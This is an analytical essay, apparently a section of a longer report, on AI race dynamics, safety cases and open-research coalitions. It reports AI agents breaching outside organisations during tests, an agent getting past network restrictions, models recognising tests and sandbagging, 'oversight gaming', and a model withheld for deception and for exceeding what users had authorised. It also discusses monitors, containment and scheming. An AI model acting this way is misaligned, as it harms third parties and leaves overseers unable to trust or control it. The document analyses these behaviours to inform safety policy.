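The best reply is that safety work can achieve much more in some months than in others. Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress for perhaps weeks to months once AGI exists, because researchers could then study the real system and use it in their work. A short lead used at that point could achieve far more than the upper rows of the table suggest. But the developer would have to stop just when its product was most valuable and its rival was closing in. Bostrom himself says the value of safety tests depends crucially on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the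 results.

Aschenbrenner's version requires even more of a government. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that he assumes the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and could then either intimidate Beijing into a safety agreement or disarm it with acceptable losses. He also assumes that Washington would prioritize safety once it was ahead. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator at home, which is a problem for his argument because his great fear is lasting totalitarian rule.

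### Three arguments against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant most of the sprinters' assumptions and still conclude that racing is bad for the racer. One of their three arguments is that solving alignment would remove only one danger among several. They list five routes to catastrophe:

- a misaligned AGI takes over;
- a small group uses an obedient AGI to seize power;
- a state starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI;
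- rapid change disrupts one part of society after another until the whole breaks down;
- people gradually hand over power to AI systems because competition rewards it.

Only the first requires AI that disobeys its makers. The route through war is perhaps the least familiar. AI might become good enough at finding submarines and missile launchers to threaten a country's ability to answer a nuclear attack. Just believing this had happened could make a government quicker to launch in a crisis. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote with Matthew Rendall, gives some reasons for doubt. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence, and leaders may dismiss the idea as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba when it feared a shift in the balance of power.

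Their argument about social remedies seems to me stronger than anything sprinters have said against it.

Laws, treaties and public habits take time to form, and faster AI does little to speed them up. A race also rewards secrecy, which makes public debate harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI can help people deliberate, but better software will not by itself produce an agreement between the United States and China.

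The remaining argument concerns safety research, much of which tests models for dangerous abilities or hidden aims. These tests are of little use to a developer that cannot stop when the results are bad. Racing also gives researchers less time to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it, half as long if development goes twice as fast.

Sprinters reply, as Amodei did in 2023 when discussing a pause, that safety research needs strong models, so slowing the frontier would slow safety too. This is a fair point, but sprinting still leaves less time for safety work with each generation of models. More money could make up for the lost time if it paid for more safety work every month, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a race to push people and computing power towards capability instead.

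They also claim that a country that races makes its rival race too, by persuading it that restraint is hopeless and that losing would be a disaster. In 2025 they saw no true race between states, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open for anyone to download. In 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* still found no clear public sign that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. It adds that the US government has allowed sales of Nvidia's advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is hard to reconcile with an all-out race.

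But public behaviour is weak evidence about a secret programme. Webster also sees little sign of a Chinese sprint, but he relays a warning from Julian Gewirtz that Beijing may be covertly committed to reaching AGI first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its opponent is certain to race. Their argument therefore applies more strongly to governments, which can still avoid starting a race, than to the companies, which are already in one.

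### What speed has yielded so far

Developers report that AI now does a great deal of their research work. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to produce these estimates, so they need outside checking.

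OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

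These shares are a poor measure of how much faster the research goes, because writing code is only part of research. If coding took 40 percent of a team's time and AI halved that time, the team would be just 25 percent faster. In September 2026, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI.

The finding weakens two of the sprinters' claims. A small lead is unlikely to become decisive unless AI greatly speeds up research, and the hope of doing years of safety work in a few months depends on the same speed-up. That speed-up could still come, since the share of work that Claude leads rose steeply within six months. But a developer that sprints today because it expects the speed-up is betting on something that Anthropic's own measurements do not yet show.

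### When agents reached outside systems

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. A *Brief independent investigation*, published on 26 August by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR judged that their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

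Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. Three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In one case, harmful software from a model ran on 15 systems. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Both companies paused some of their work afterwards.

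The immediate failure was in containment. A slow developer could have had the same breaches if it ran the same agents behind the same weak barriers, and sound barriers might have prevented them even at a fast developer. A sprinter can therefore argue that the remedy is better engineering rather than slower progress.

Better barriers would not fix the agents' behaviour, though. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the METR and OpenAI reports as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. A gap in a barrier also becomes more dangerous as the agents behind it become more capable, and a sprint makes them more capable as fast as possible. The September incident came two months after the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that OpenAI's safeguards were not keeping up with its models. However, careless work could produce the same pattern at any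 speed, and no slow developer has similar agents to compare with OpenAI's.

The incidents are stronger evidence against the idea that having a careful developer in the lead is enough protection. Anthropic has long used roughly that argument to justify its place at the frontier, and its models still broke into three organisations.

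## How would a safety case decide when development may go ahead?

A developer that works by safety case has to do more than mean well. Other people have to be able to check its argument.

### Claim, setting, argument, evidence, reviewer

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into an objective, a scope, an argument and evidence. The objective is the claim the developer has to establish, for example that the risk is below a stated limit. The scope is the setting in which the claim holds, such as who can use the model and which safeguards are running. The argument explains why the evidence, mostly test results and expert reports, is enough to establish the claim. Everyone starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. A reviewer inside or outside the company looks for flaws in the case, and a decision-maker such as the board or a regulator then decides whether development may go ahead.

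A safety case has to claim that the system itself is safe. A developer that has run every recommended test and fully followed its own policy still has to explain why a system that passes is safe enough, which means defending the tests and the policy as well as the results.

Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to assure safety by following design rules. Accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s led people to question this, because a company could follow every rule without thinking hard about how its own plant might fail. Under the safety case approach, companies became responsible for that thinking. Aerospace, defence and the makers of self-driving cars have since adopted the approach.

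Safety cases have long been in use, and Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider them effective but that there is little empirical evidence for this. Critics, including the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, think they create false confidence, because a good one is very hard to write and just as hard to review. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), whose background is in safety assurance, criticise the foundations of AI researchers' own versions in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

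### One case, from the top claim to the evidence

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model that anyone with a free account could use. The model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and an AI assistant would watch for misuse and report it to staff. The top claim is that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in 10 million a year. They argue that the model isn't capable enough to cause such an event, even if it tried.

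For that argument to work, four things have to be true, and the evidence in the sketch fits under them:

1. A list of "red lines", or dangerous capabilities, covers every plausible route to such an event. The developer offers a report on how it identified the risks, which outsiders have checked.
2. A model that crosses none of the red lines cannot cause such an event. The developer offers the results of consulting experts on where to draw them.
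3. This model crosses none of them. The developer offers its test results and a report by outside red-teamers, people whose job is to make the model misbehave.
4. The model will stay below the red lines while people use it. The developer offers a forecast of how far better prompts and tools could improve it, and leaves a margin for a year of such improvement. Once the margin is gone, it has to write a new case.

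Suppose one red line is the ability to guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, and the model fails every test of it. A reviewer then finds signs that the model recognised the tests and answered badly on purpose. The third claim loses its support, so the whole case fails, however good the rest is. The developer would need evidence that holds even if the model deliberately underperforms, perhaps from training it further on the tested tasks.

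Experience also could not confirm the figure of one in 10 million, because supporting it at the usual 95 percent confidence would take about 30 million years of use without such an event. The safety case therefore depends on its argument, and even small doubts about that argument can put the estimated risk far above the limit. If there is a 1 percent chance that the red lines miss a route to disaster, and a one-in-1,000 chance a year that the model then causes one, the risk is already 100 times the limit. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that their sketch would be sufficient, even for near-term systems.

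This kind of argument is becoming harder to make for the strongest models. In August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra, then its next model, might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes what a developer can argue when it cannot rule out a dangerous ability: that the controls around the system are strong enough, that the system can be trusted not to use its abilities for harm, or, for much more powerful AI, that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

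Trustworthiness is much harder to show than inability. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) proposes training a system by having AI debate AI, so that honesty becomes the winning strategy. The sketch needs four claims to be true: the system has become good at debate, being good at debate means that it is mostly honest, it will stay about as honest once in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors. A reviewer who is 90 percent sure of each claim and treats them as independent should be only 66 percent sure of all four. The sketch also lists research problems that need solving before the argument could be compelling.

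### How a safety case sets the pace

A safety case slows a developer down only at the points where the developer needs one, which could be before training, before employees use the model, and before release. Many company policies focus mostly on release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, bars the release of a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. It extends the safeguard requirement to development only for models that reach the "Critical" level.

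A release gate comes too late for some dangers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, and no customer was using them. In the same month, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model trained for long-running tasks that, during limited use inside the company, failed in new ways that OpenAI's tests had not captured. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added monitoring before letting some staff use the model again.

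By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from sealed-off research to use by employees, and another before release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies mainly on containment during research, when nobody yet knows how well the model behaves. As the model gains access to the outside world, the case for going ahead has to rest more on its good behaviour.

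Someone must also decide how large an advance requires a new safety case. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want common standards to set a series of capability thresholds, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Each company would have to prove that its safeguards are adequate before its models pass the next threshold. They would measure capability largely by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without reaching the next threshold.

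When a safety case fails, the developer can allow fewer users or tools, add safeguards, return to an earlier version, or retrain the model instead of giving it up. The delay lasts until the developer can make a sound safety case. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* recounts that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorised, but hoped to train later models from the same base.

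The same burden of proof can apply on a short timescale. If OpenAI's monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

With a numerical limit on risk, one can calculate the fastest pace it allows. Setting the hazard in Gan's formula equal to the limit gives the following, where S is again the stock of safety knowledge:

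fastest pace = (limit × e^S − state hazard) / step hazard

The invented company from the first section has systems that carry a state hazard of 1 percent a month, and its next milestone adds a total step hazard of 0.12. In this example, the limit is 1 percent a month.

| What safety research has achieved so far | Fastest permitted pace | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No progress | Never |
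| Halved the hazard | 1/12 of the way each month | 12 months |
| Quartered the hazard | 1/4 of the way each month | 4 months |

In the first row, the systems already in use take up the whole allowance. If their state hazard were 2 percent, the company could not meet the limit even by stopping all training, and would have to withdraw some of those systems. In the other two rows, a company that wants to go faster has to do more safety research first. This is the main attraction of a limit, because a sprinter has no such reason to pay for safety research.

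### Who judges the case

OpenAI judges its own safety case. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. These people know the system best and can act within hours. But they belong to a company that loses money and falls behind its competitors when it decides not to go ahead, and the staff who write the case know which decision their employer would prefer.

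thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes the essay in which David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with each major launch, explained his resignation. Robinson wrote that AI companies are not being nearly careful enough, and that the remedy has to go deeper than specific rules or new laws, to the culture inside the companies. This is one man's testimony, but few people were better placed to see how such documents are produced. A reviewer would struggle to detect the problem he describes, because people writing a safety case can be honest and still stop looking for problems once they have enough evidence to justify going ahead.

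One remedy is to make disagreement a formal part of the process. OpenAI's training guidelines call for written dissents, in which staff imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain how. The guidelines also require the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist to approve a run. Thezvi would add the board and ordinary technical staff to that list, so that the power to block a run isn't confined to one level of management.

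Outside assessors have less to lose from a refusal. But they depend on the company for access, and if it also pays them, they have their own reason to be lenient. They would also need the authority to enforce a refusal. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes such authority, though for a single national project rather than competing companies. The project would have to present a safety case at formal checkpoints before each new stage of development. A board of technical experts, with legal power from Congress, could then refuse to let the project train a new model or give a system wider permissions.

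A government can set the acceptable level of risk, which neither a company nor its auditor should choose for itself. It can also apply the same level to everyone, so that a careful company doesn't lose its customers to a careless one. But a government can also make these decisions badly. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. If that's accurate, American developers have had releases blocked without being able to make a safety case, since nobody can argue that a model meets a standard they haven't seen. ARI wants the federal government to hold every large developer's safety policy to published minimum standards.

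The AI Futures Project's plan combines the outside assessors with the government cap. In its worked example, this regime cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent in a full-speed run to about 40 percent. Both figures are the authors' judgements. At a constant risk of 1 percent a month, the cumulative risk would reach 40 percent after about 51 months.

Eli Lifland, a member of the group, made separate estimates for *AI 2040*. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that he gives a near-full-speed race a 25 percent chance of avoiding takeover by a misaligned AI, and domestic regulation a 45 percent chance. The remaining risk is 75 percent in the first case, as in the worked example, but 55 percent in the second. Lifland's category covers more kinds of regulation than a risk cap, and he says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers. Both sets of estimates also come from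 the same small organisation, so outsiders can probably conclude only that its members expect regulation to help a good deal but still leave a great deal of danger.

An aviation engineer would not call a 40 percent chance of catastrophe "acceptably safe". The cap limits a risk that the group expects the world to take anyway. It also depends on assessors agreeing about the size of that risk, which nobody can measure. If one assessor puts a company's risk at 0.5 percent a month and another puts it at 3 percent, whether the company must slow down depends on whose estimate counts.

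### From a pledge to pause to a plan for training

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the practice of publishing such policies to an idea that METR introduced in 2023. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. It set capability thresholds, described the safeguards each would require, and pledged to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. The policy therefore had the essential feature of the safety-case approach, which is a condition fixed in advance under which the company would stop. It was not yet a safety case, because it covered all of the company's models rather than defending a single one.

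Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 centres on risk reports and roadmaps for safety work, and it drops the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

The rewrite changes what happens after a safety case fails. Under the old pledge, the decision to stop depended on the model and its safeguards. Now it also depends on how close the nearest rival is, which has no bearing on how dangerous the model is. Anthropic can defend the change by pointing to the logic of the race, and a pledge that nobody expects a company to keep is worth little. But companies are most tempted to cut corners in a close race, so the policy is now weaker when the old pledge would have mattered most.

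That September, by contrast, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that no developer should continue a frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward.) Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that doesn't arise in aviation or nuclear power.

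The guidelines are fairly concrete, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of them. Developers should clean up training tasks so that a model doesn't earn rewards by cheating, and store records of what agents did that nobody can alter. An alarm should be able to pause a run automatically before it does harm. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so OpenAI's other reviews cover its internal use and release of models.

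Thezvi thinks that if OpenAI took every precaution on its list, it would be far ahead of current practice but would still not have a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He is right, because a list of precautions shows how hard a developer tried, and engineers turned to safety cases because that was not enough. The item on OpenAI's list closest to a real safety case is the request for a complete account of the remaining risk. Thezvi would also count a model's attempt to break the rules as an incident, even if a safeguard blocked it or the model gave up.

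Current risk reports have a similar weakness. OpenAI published results from a simulation that tested GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's coding work. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. That is good news, but the rate may still be too high, and a more capable model can do more damage each time it misbehaves. To turn the comparison into a safety case, OpenAI would have to say what rate is low enough, and why.

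### Tests that models recognise, and reasoning that hides

Every argument so far depends on tests, and models increasingly recognise them. In its guidelines, OpenAI proposes that developers track how often this happens and block the run if the rate exceeds a set threshold. This is sound because a reviewer should give little weight to a test that the model recognised. But to apply the threshold, the developer has to know when a model has recognised a test.

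Developers currently find out whether a model has noticed a test largely by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. In its report on Astra, OpenAI uses "metagaming" for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, and "oversight gaming" for cases in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that makes the test result less meaningful. The company stresses that it measures only what models put into words, so it would not count a model that notices the test but writes nothing about it.

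The evidence is therefore only as good as the written reasoning, and according to InfoCom, OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. OpenAI's first response is to hide the reasoning from automated graders during training, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning could learn to produce it while behaving as badly as before. OpenAI also tests how well monitors can detect misconduct, both during training and before release, and Altman and Brockman want the criteria for passing their first capability threshold to focus on this. Under such criteria, a developer that could no longer follow what its models were doing would have to stop. That seems right, though it gives the developer no way to start again.

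Another reply is to build a case that holds even if the model is hiding something. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) consider models that covertly pursue their own aims. A developer might argue that such a model isn't capable of deceiving its developers, or that the controls around the model would prevent a disaster even if it tried to cause one. The second argument doesn't depend on knowing the model's aims, but the controls must hold against a capable opponent. To test this, OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its sealed environments. The test works as long as those models try their hardest, but a model that is hiding something might not. OpenAI also concluded from the Hugging Face attack that it should not rely on containment alone.

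### How much risk is acceptable?

Better tests would not settle how much risk a developer may run. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows a chance of less than one in 10 million a year of an event with 1,000 deaths. The AI Futures Project's example would allow each company an existential risk of 1 percent a month, or about 11 percent a year, which is more than a million times as likely and a far worse outcome. Anthropic's 2024 sketches of safety cases for a hypothetical model that might be able to cause a catastrophe and sabotage its own tests set no risk target. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants a regulator to prohibit superintelligence outright, so a developer could not get permission to build it by arguing that the risk was low.

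These limits are so far apart partly because they have different bases. A limit borrowed from other industries reflects the risk people already accept from aircraft and power stations. No frontier developer could show that it meets such a limit, so applying it today would amount to a ban. The 1 percent cap is based on how dangerous its authors think the race already is and what a government could realistically impose. It would permit a risk that most people have never agreed to.

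OpenAI proposes international standards as a remedy, which could define what counts as good evidence and how rigorous safeguards must be, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Reviewers could then compare one company's case with another's, and companies would find it harder to pick whichever tests suit them. Somebody would still have to choose the limit, and a developer that chooses its own can always find one it meets.

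## What would an open coalition share, and with whom?

If nobody trusts a developer to set its own limit, its rivals and other countries could help to set it. They would first need to know a lot about its work. Proposals for an open coalition differ mainly in what the members would share. Some cover only safety findings and test results. Others would pool computing power and control in a multinational project. The most radical would have every frontier developer publish nearly all of its research.

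### Safety findings and test results

Developers lose least by sharing what they learn about safety. The first section's three equally risky developers together run a 30 percent chance of catastrophe within a year. Suppose one of them discovers a method that halves a developer's hazard. The combined chance falls to 26 percent if only the discoverer uses the method, and to 16 percent if all three do. A catastrophe would hurt the discoverer wherever it started, so the discoverer gains by giving the method away. It might still hesitate if the method also improved its product, since customers prefer a model that reliably does what they ask.

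Companies are warier about sharing test results, which can embarrass them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* gives an idea of how much they will tell an outsider voluntarily. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta answered METR's questions about the risk of losing control of their models, and an evaluator who ran the project describes the process on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR could ask about a specific worry, such as whether any model reasons in a form that people cannot read, and all four companies said no to that question. But every question needed an obvious link to the risk, so METR could not ask a company to describe its training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they chose. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss the full material. When the evaluators could talk to more people, they heard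 many considerations that they had missed.

This kind of sharing requires no treaty and little sacrifice from a company, which is probably why it already happens. But the companies decide what outsiders learn, and a company can answer every question truthfully and keep sprinting. METR, the evaluator, hopes to learn more through embedded assessments. Secrecy in its first one was so strict that the one employee involved hid its progress from his own manager for three weeks.

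### A joint project for countries outside the race

Most countries have no frontier developer and so have no findings to trade. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that some of them, which it calls "bridge powers", build frontier models together. These countries have skilled researchers, data and some computing power, but none could keep up with the frontier alone. The paper's 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio and several researchers at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative.

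Abecassis and colleagues think that these countries otherwise face a choice between dependency and weakness. If they rely on American or Chinese systems, the supplier could copy their data, raise its prices, hold back its best models or cut them off. If they avoid those systems, they could fall behind economically and militarily. The blueprint compares four ways out:

| Strategy | Distance from the frontier | Independence | Cost |
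|---|---|---|---|
| Buy access to closed models | Several months, and the supplier can restrict access | Exposed to a cut-off | Low at first |
| Use models that anyone can download | More than six months | Some foreign dependence remains | Low |
| Back a national company | Behind, because efforts are scattered | Partial, and may need foreign owners | High for each country |
| Build models jointly | At or near the frontier, if pooling works | Shared control and guaranteed access | Shared |

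The comparison makes the joint project look too good, because the other three strategies already exist and have visible faults, while the last row describes what the project's supporters hope for.

Their economic argument is sound, though. The cost of training a model doesn't depend on how many people will use it, whereas the cost of running it grows with the number of users. Ten countries that train one model together pay for training once instead of ten times, and each then pays for its own use. Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading computing cluster will cost about $21 billion. They warn that these figures are unreliable, and others expect much higher costs. Amodei, for example, had predicted training runs of $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, a year for which the blueprint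 projects $1.1 billion. Developers also have to pay for the many failed experiments behind each finished model.

Members would contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and receive access and licensing rights in proportion. The European Union plans to have five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. According to the count used in the blueprint, in October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China had 231,000, and the other G7 countries together had 79,000. Even if all five gigafactories open on time, they will add only about half as many chips as the United States had in 2025, although newer chips are more powerful than an H100. Most would also come from American companies, so the partnership would still depend on Washington for its hardware.

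Abecassis and colleagues do not expect the partnership to match American spending. They point out that DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the frontier with much less money. They want the partnership to bet on new algorithms and on reliability, which banks and hospitals might pay for. They also think that leading researchers would come home for good pay and a worthwhile mission, and cite as evidence that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes anyone who left India or France 20 years ago and now works in California, and they don't estimate how many of these researchers would move back.

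A few core sites would house the research, so that enough talented people worked in the same place. Member states would oversee an appointed leadership that could act without consulting them on every decision. Countries could join as full members or as research partners. Members would get more say in international negotiations and guaranteed, cheap access to the models, which their companies could use to build products. Abecassis and colleagues argue that members would benefit even if the project never reached the frontier, because they would still have the data centres, the data and the trained staff.

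The partnership would share control among its members, but it wouldn't slow anyone down, because its purpose is to catch up with American and Chinese developers. In the race models described earlier, another competitor usually makes catastrophe more likely. One joint project would at least be safer than ten national ones, and it would have no shareholders demanding quick profits. Abecassis and colleagues also hope that its responsible reputation would attract scarce researchers and so push other developers to behave better. This resembles Anthropic's argument for staying at the frontier and has the same weakness, since a developer has to keep up in the race to have that influence. The partnership could probably do more for safety in negotiations, because the United States and China would find it hard to make rules without a group of countries that had its own frontier model.

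### Plan A: one rising ceiling and published research

Plan A, the course that the AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*, would bring the leading developers into the coalition as well. Daniel Kokotajlo explained its four principles to 80,000 Hours:

- Governments buy time by banning explosive progress through automated AI research. AI keeps improving, but at something like its historical pace.
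- Developers publish what goes on in their research data centres, including how they design, train and align their models. Customers' conversations stay private.
- Many companies in many countries catch up with the frontier, so that no company or government controls the only powerful AI.
- Progress stays reversible. If the deal collapses, the parties destroy the data centres built since it began, so that a new race doesn't start with far more computing power than the old one had.

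Kokotajlo thinks the first two principles would largely bring about the third, because companies that are behind can catch up when the leaders slow down and publish their methods.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of Plan A, describes how the speed limit would work. The United States and China would first arrange to inspect nearly all of each other's AI chips. They would then set a ceiling on how capable AI may become, and raise it for both countries at the same time and rate. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba would keep training and selling models below the ceiling, and people everywhere could use them. The ceiling would stop rising in the mid-2030s, when AI reached the level of the best human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs would then work on alignment under close guard. The pause could run past the scenario's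 date of 2040 if alignment remained unsolved.

The ceiling rises because its designers think going too slowly is also dangerous. Arms-control agreements rarely last forever. Alexander cites the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years, and the START treaties between the United States and Russia, which held for decades before they lapsed. He adds that a country might hide about 1.5 percent of its chips and, after more than a decade, use them to build a decisive weapon. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a dangerous model might eventually need no more hardware than a university owns. Because all three dangers grow with time, the coalition would have to finish its safety work within a decade or two.

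In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo said developers should be open about "everything but the model weights" (weights are a model's trained parameters). As Planned Obsolescence describes it, outsiders could see nearly everything a company's own researchers see and run the same experiments. Someone who doubted a claim in a safety case could test it directly, without first persuading the company that the question was relevant. Researchers at rival companies would be especially good reviewers, because they know the technology and have strong reason to expose a competitor's mistakes.

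Publication would also change what companies want to discover. A developer might now work on models whose reasoning nobody can read because it fears that a rival will do so first and gain an advantage. Under Plan A, the developer would see that no rival was trying, and would have to share any advantage it found. If it built such models anyway, it would lose a useful way of monitoring them and gain very little.

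The group that wrote the plan gives it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe, which 80,000 Hours compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Together, these figures imply a 4 to 17 percent chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. The same group put the risk under its domestic risk cap at about 40 percent, so it evidently believes the international deal would be much safer.

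### Open research is different from open weights

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't take them back. Anyone with enough chips can run the model, retrain it to remove its safeguards, and pass on copies. Someone who has only the research must still train a model, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars at the frontier in 2025. Companies that release weights often keep their training data and methods private. Plan A would instead publish the methods and keep the weights secure.

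To keep the weights from leaking, the plan would limit the data leaving a research data centre to about one megabyte a second. Alexander says that stealing a model over the network would then take decades, but this is true only of a model that takes up several hundred terabytes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, could be copied out in less than 12 days. The plan would therefore rely heavily on its other safeguard, a public copy of everything that leaves, and on someone noticing weights disguised as ordinary data.

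Securing a model's weights protects the public only as long as no downloadable model is equally capable. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were more than six months behind closed ones overall, and about three months behind on some abilities. Those estimates predate the models of 2026. They also measure the gap in time, and when progress speeds up, a six-month gap can mean a much larger difference in capability.

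The main worry about open weights is misuse. In May 2025, Anthropic put stronger protections around Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. If an open-weight model reached the same level six months later, anyone could download it and use it without those protections. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press for a ban on such releases. A ban would reduce the danger, but countries that relied on open models would fall further behind.

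Open research could also make existing open-weight models more dangerous. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objects that people might use newly published techniques to improve models they have already downloaded. No treaty could recall those copies. Plan A would limit the damage by slowing the discovery of new techniques and keeping large stocks of chips under inspection, but neither measure would stop people from using a technique that worked on modest hardware. This seems the most serious technical objection to publishing everything, and a coalition could partly address it by delaying publication of methods that improve old models with little compute.

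### Would publication speed up the research it should slow?

Sharing discoveries has sped up AI progress in the past. Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement recalls that Google freely published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic built their success on it. The commenter proposes showing new methods only to researchers with a security clearance, and stationing Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. A third reader replied that both governments would then know about any breakthrough, and each could use it in secret.

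The group replies that a company has less reason to search for better algorithms if it must immediately share them with its competitors. Progress would then come mainly from adding chips, which inspectors can count. But the first company to use a method can still profit from it, and many researchers want to publish. According to a commenter, a member of the plan's team accepted much of this on a podcast and said that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulation.

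That is a lot to ask of regulators. A critic in the same discussion imagines an Indian company publishing a technique that seems only to make its model more pleasant to use. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time it has discussed the matter with its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and America have copied the technique. Tests then suggest that the technique makes models more inclined to scheme, and only presidents and prime ministers can get it withdrawn. The critic doubts that such a system could slow progress by more than a factor of two.

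Taking twice as long might not be enough, since in the first section's example it lowered the risk only when safety research was fairly productive. If regulators can do no better, the case for publication depends largely on how much it would speed up safety research. Publication would surely help, because far more people could study the newest models, but nobody knows whether it would help enough.

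Publication would also help secret projects. The group guesses, very roughly, that 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak to them if developers published everything except the weights and a little other sensitive material. If inspectors released only redacted reports, it guesses 47 percent, because researchers would still take ideas home. Keeping researchers and inspectors locked inside the data centre would cut the leak to 14 percent, but outsiders could then check almost nothing. The group accepts the extra 20 points of leakage from full publication over redacted reports because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects, which would have few chips. That choice is reasonable if inspectors can find nearly all the chips, but much riskier if they can't.

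### What companies and Washington would lose

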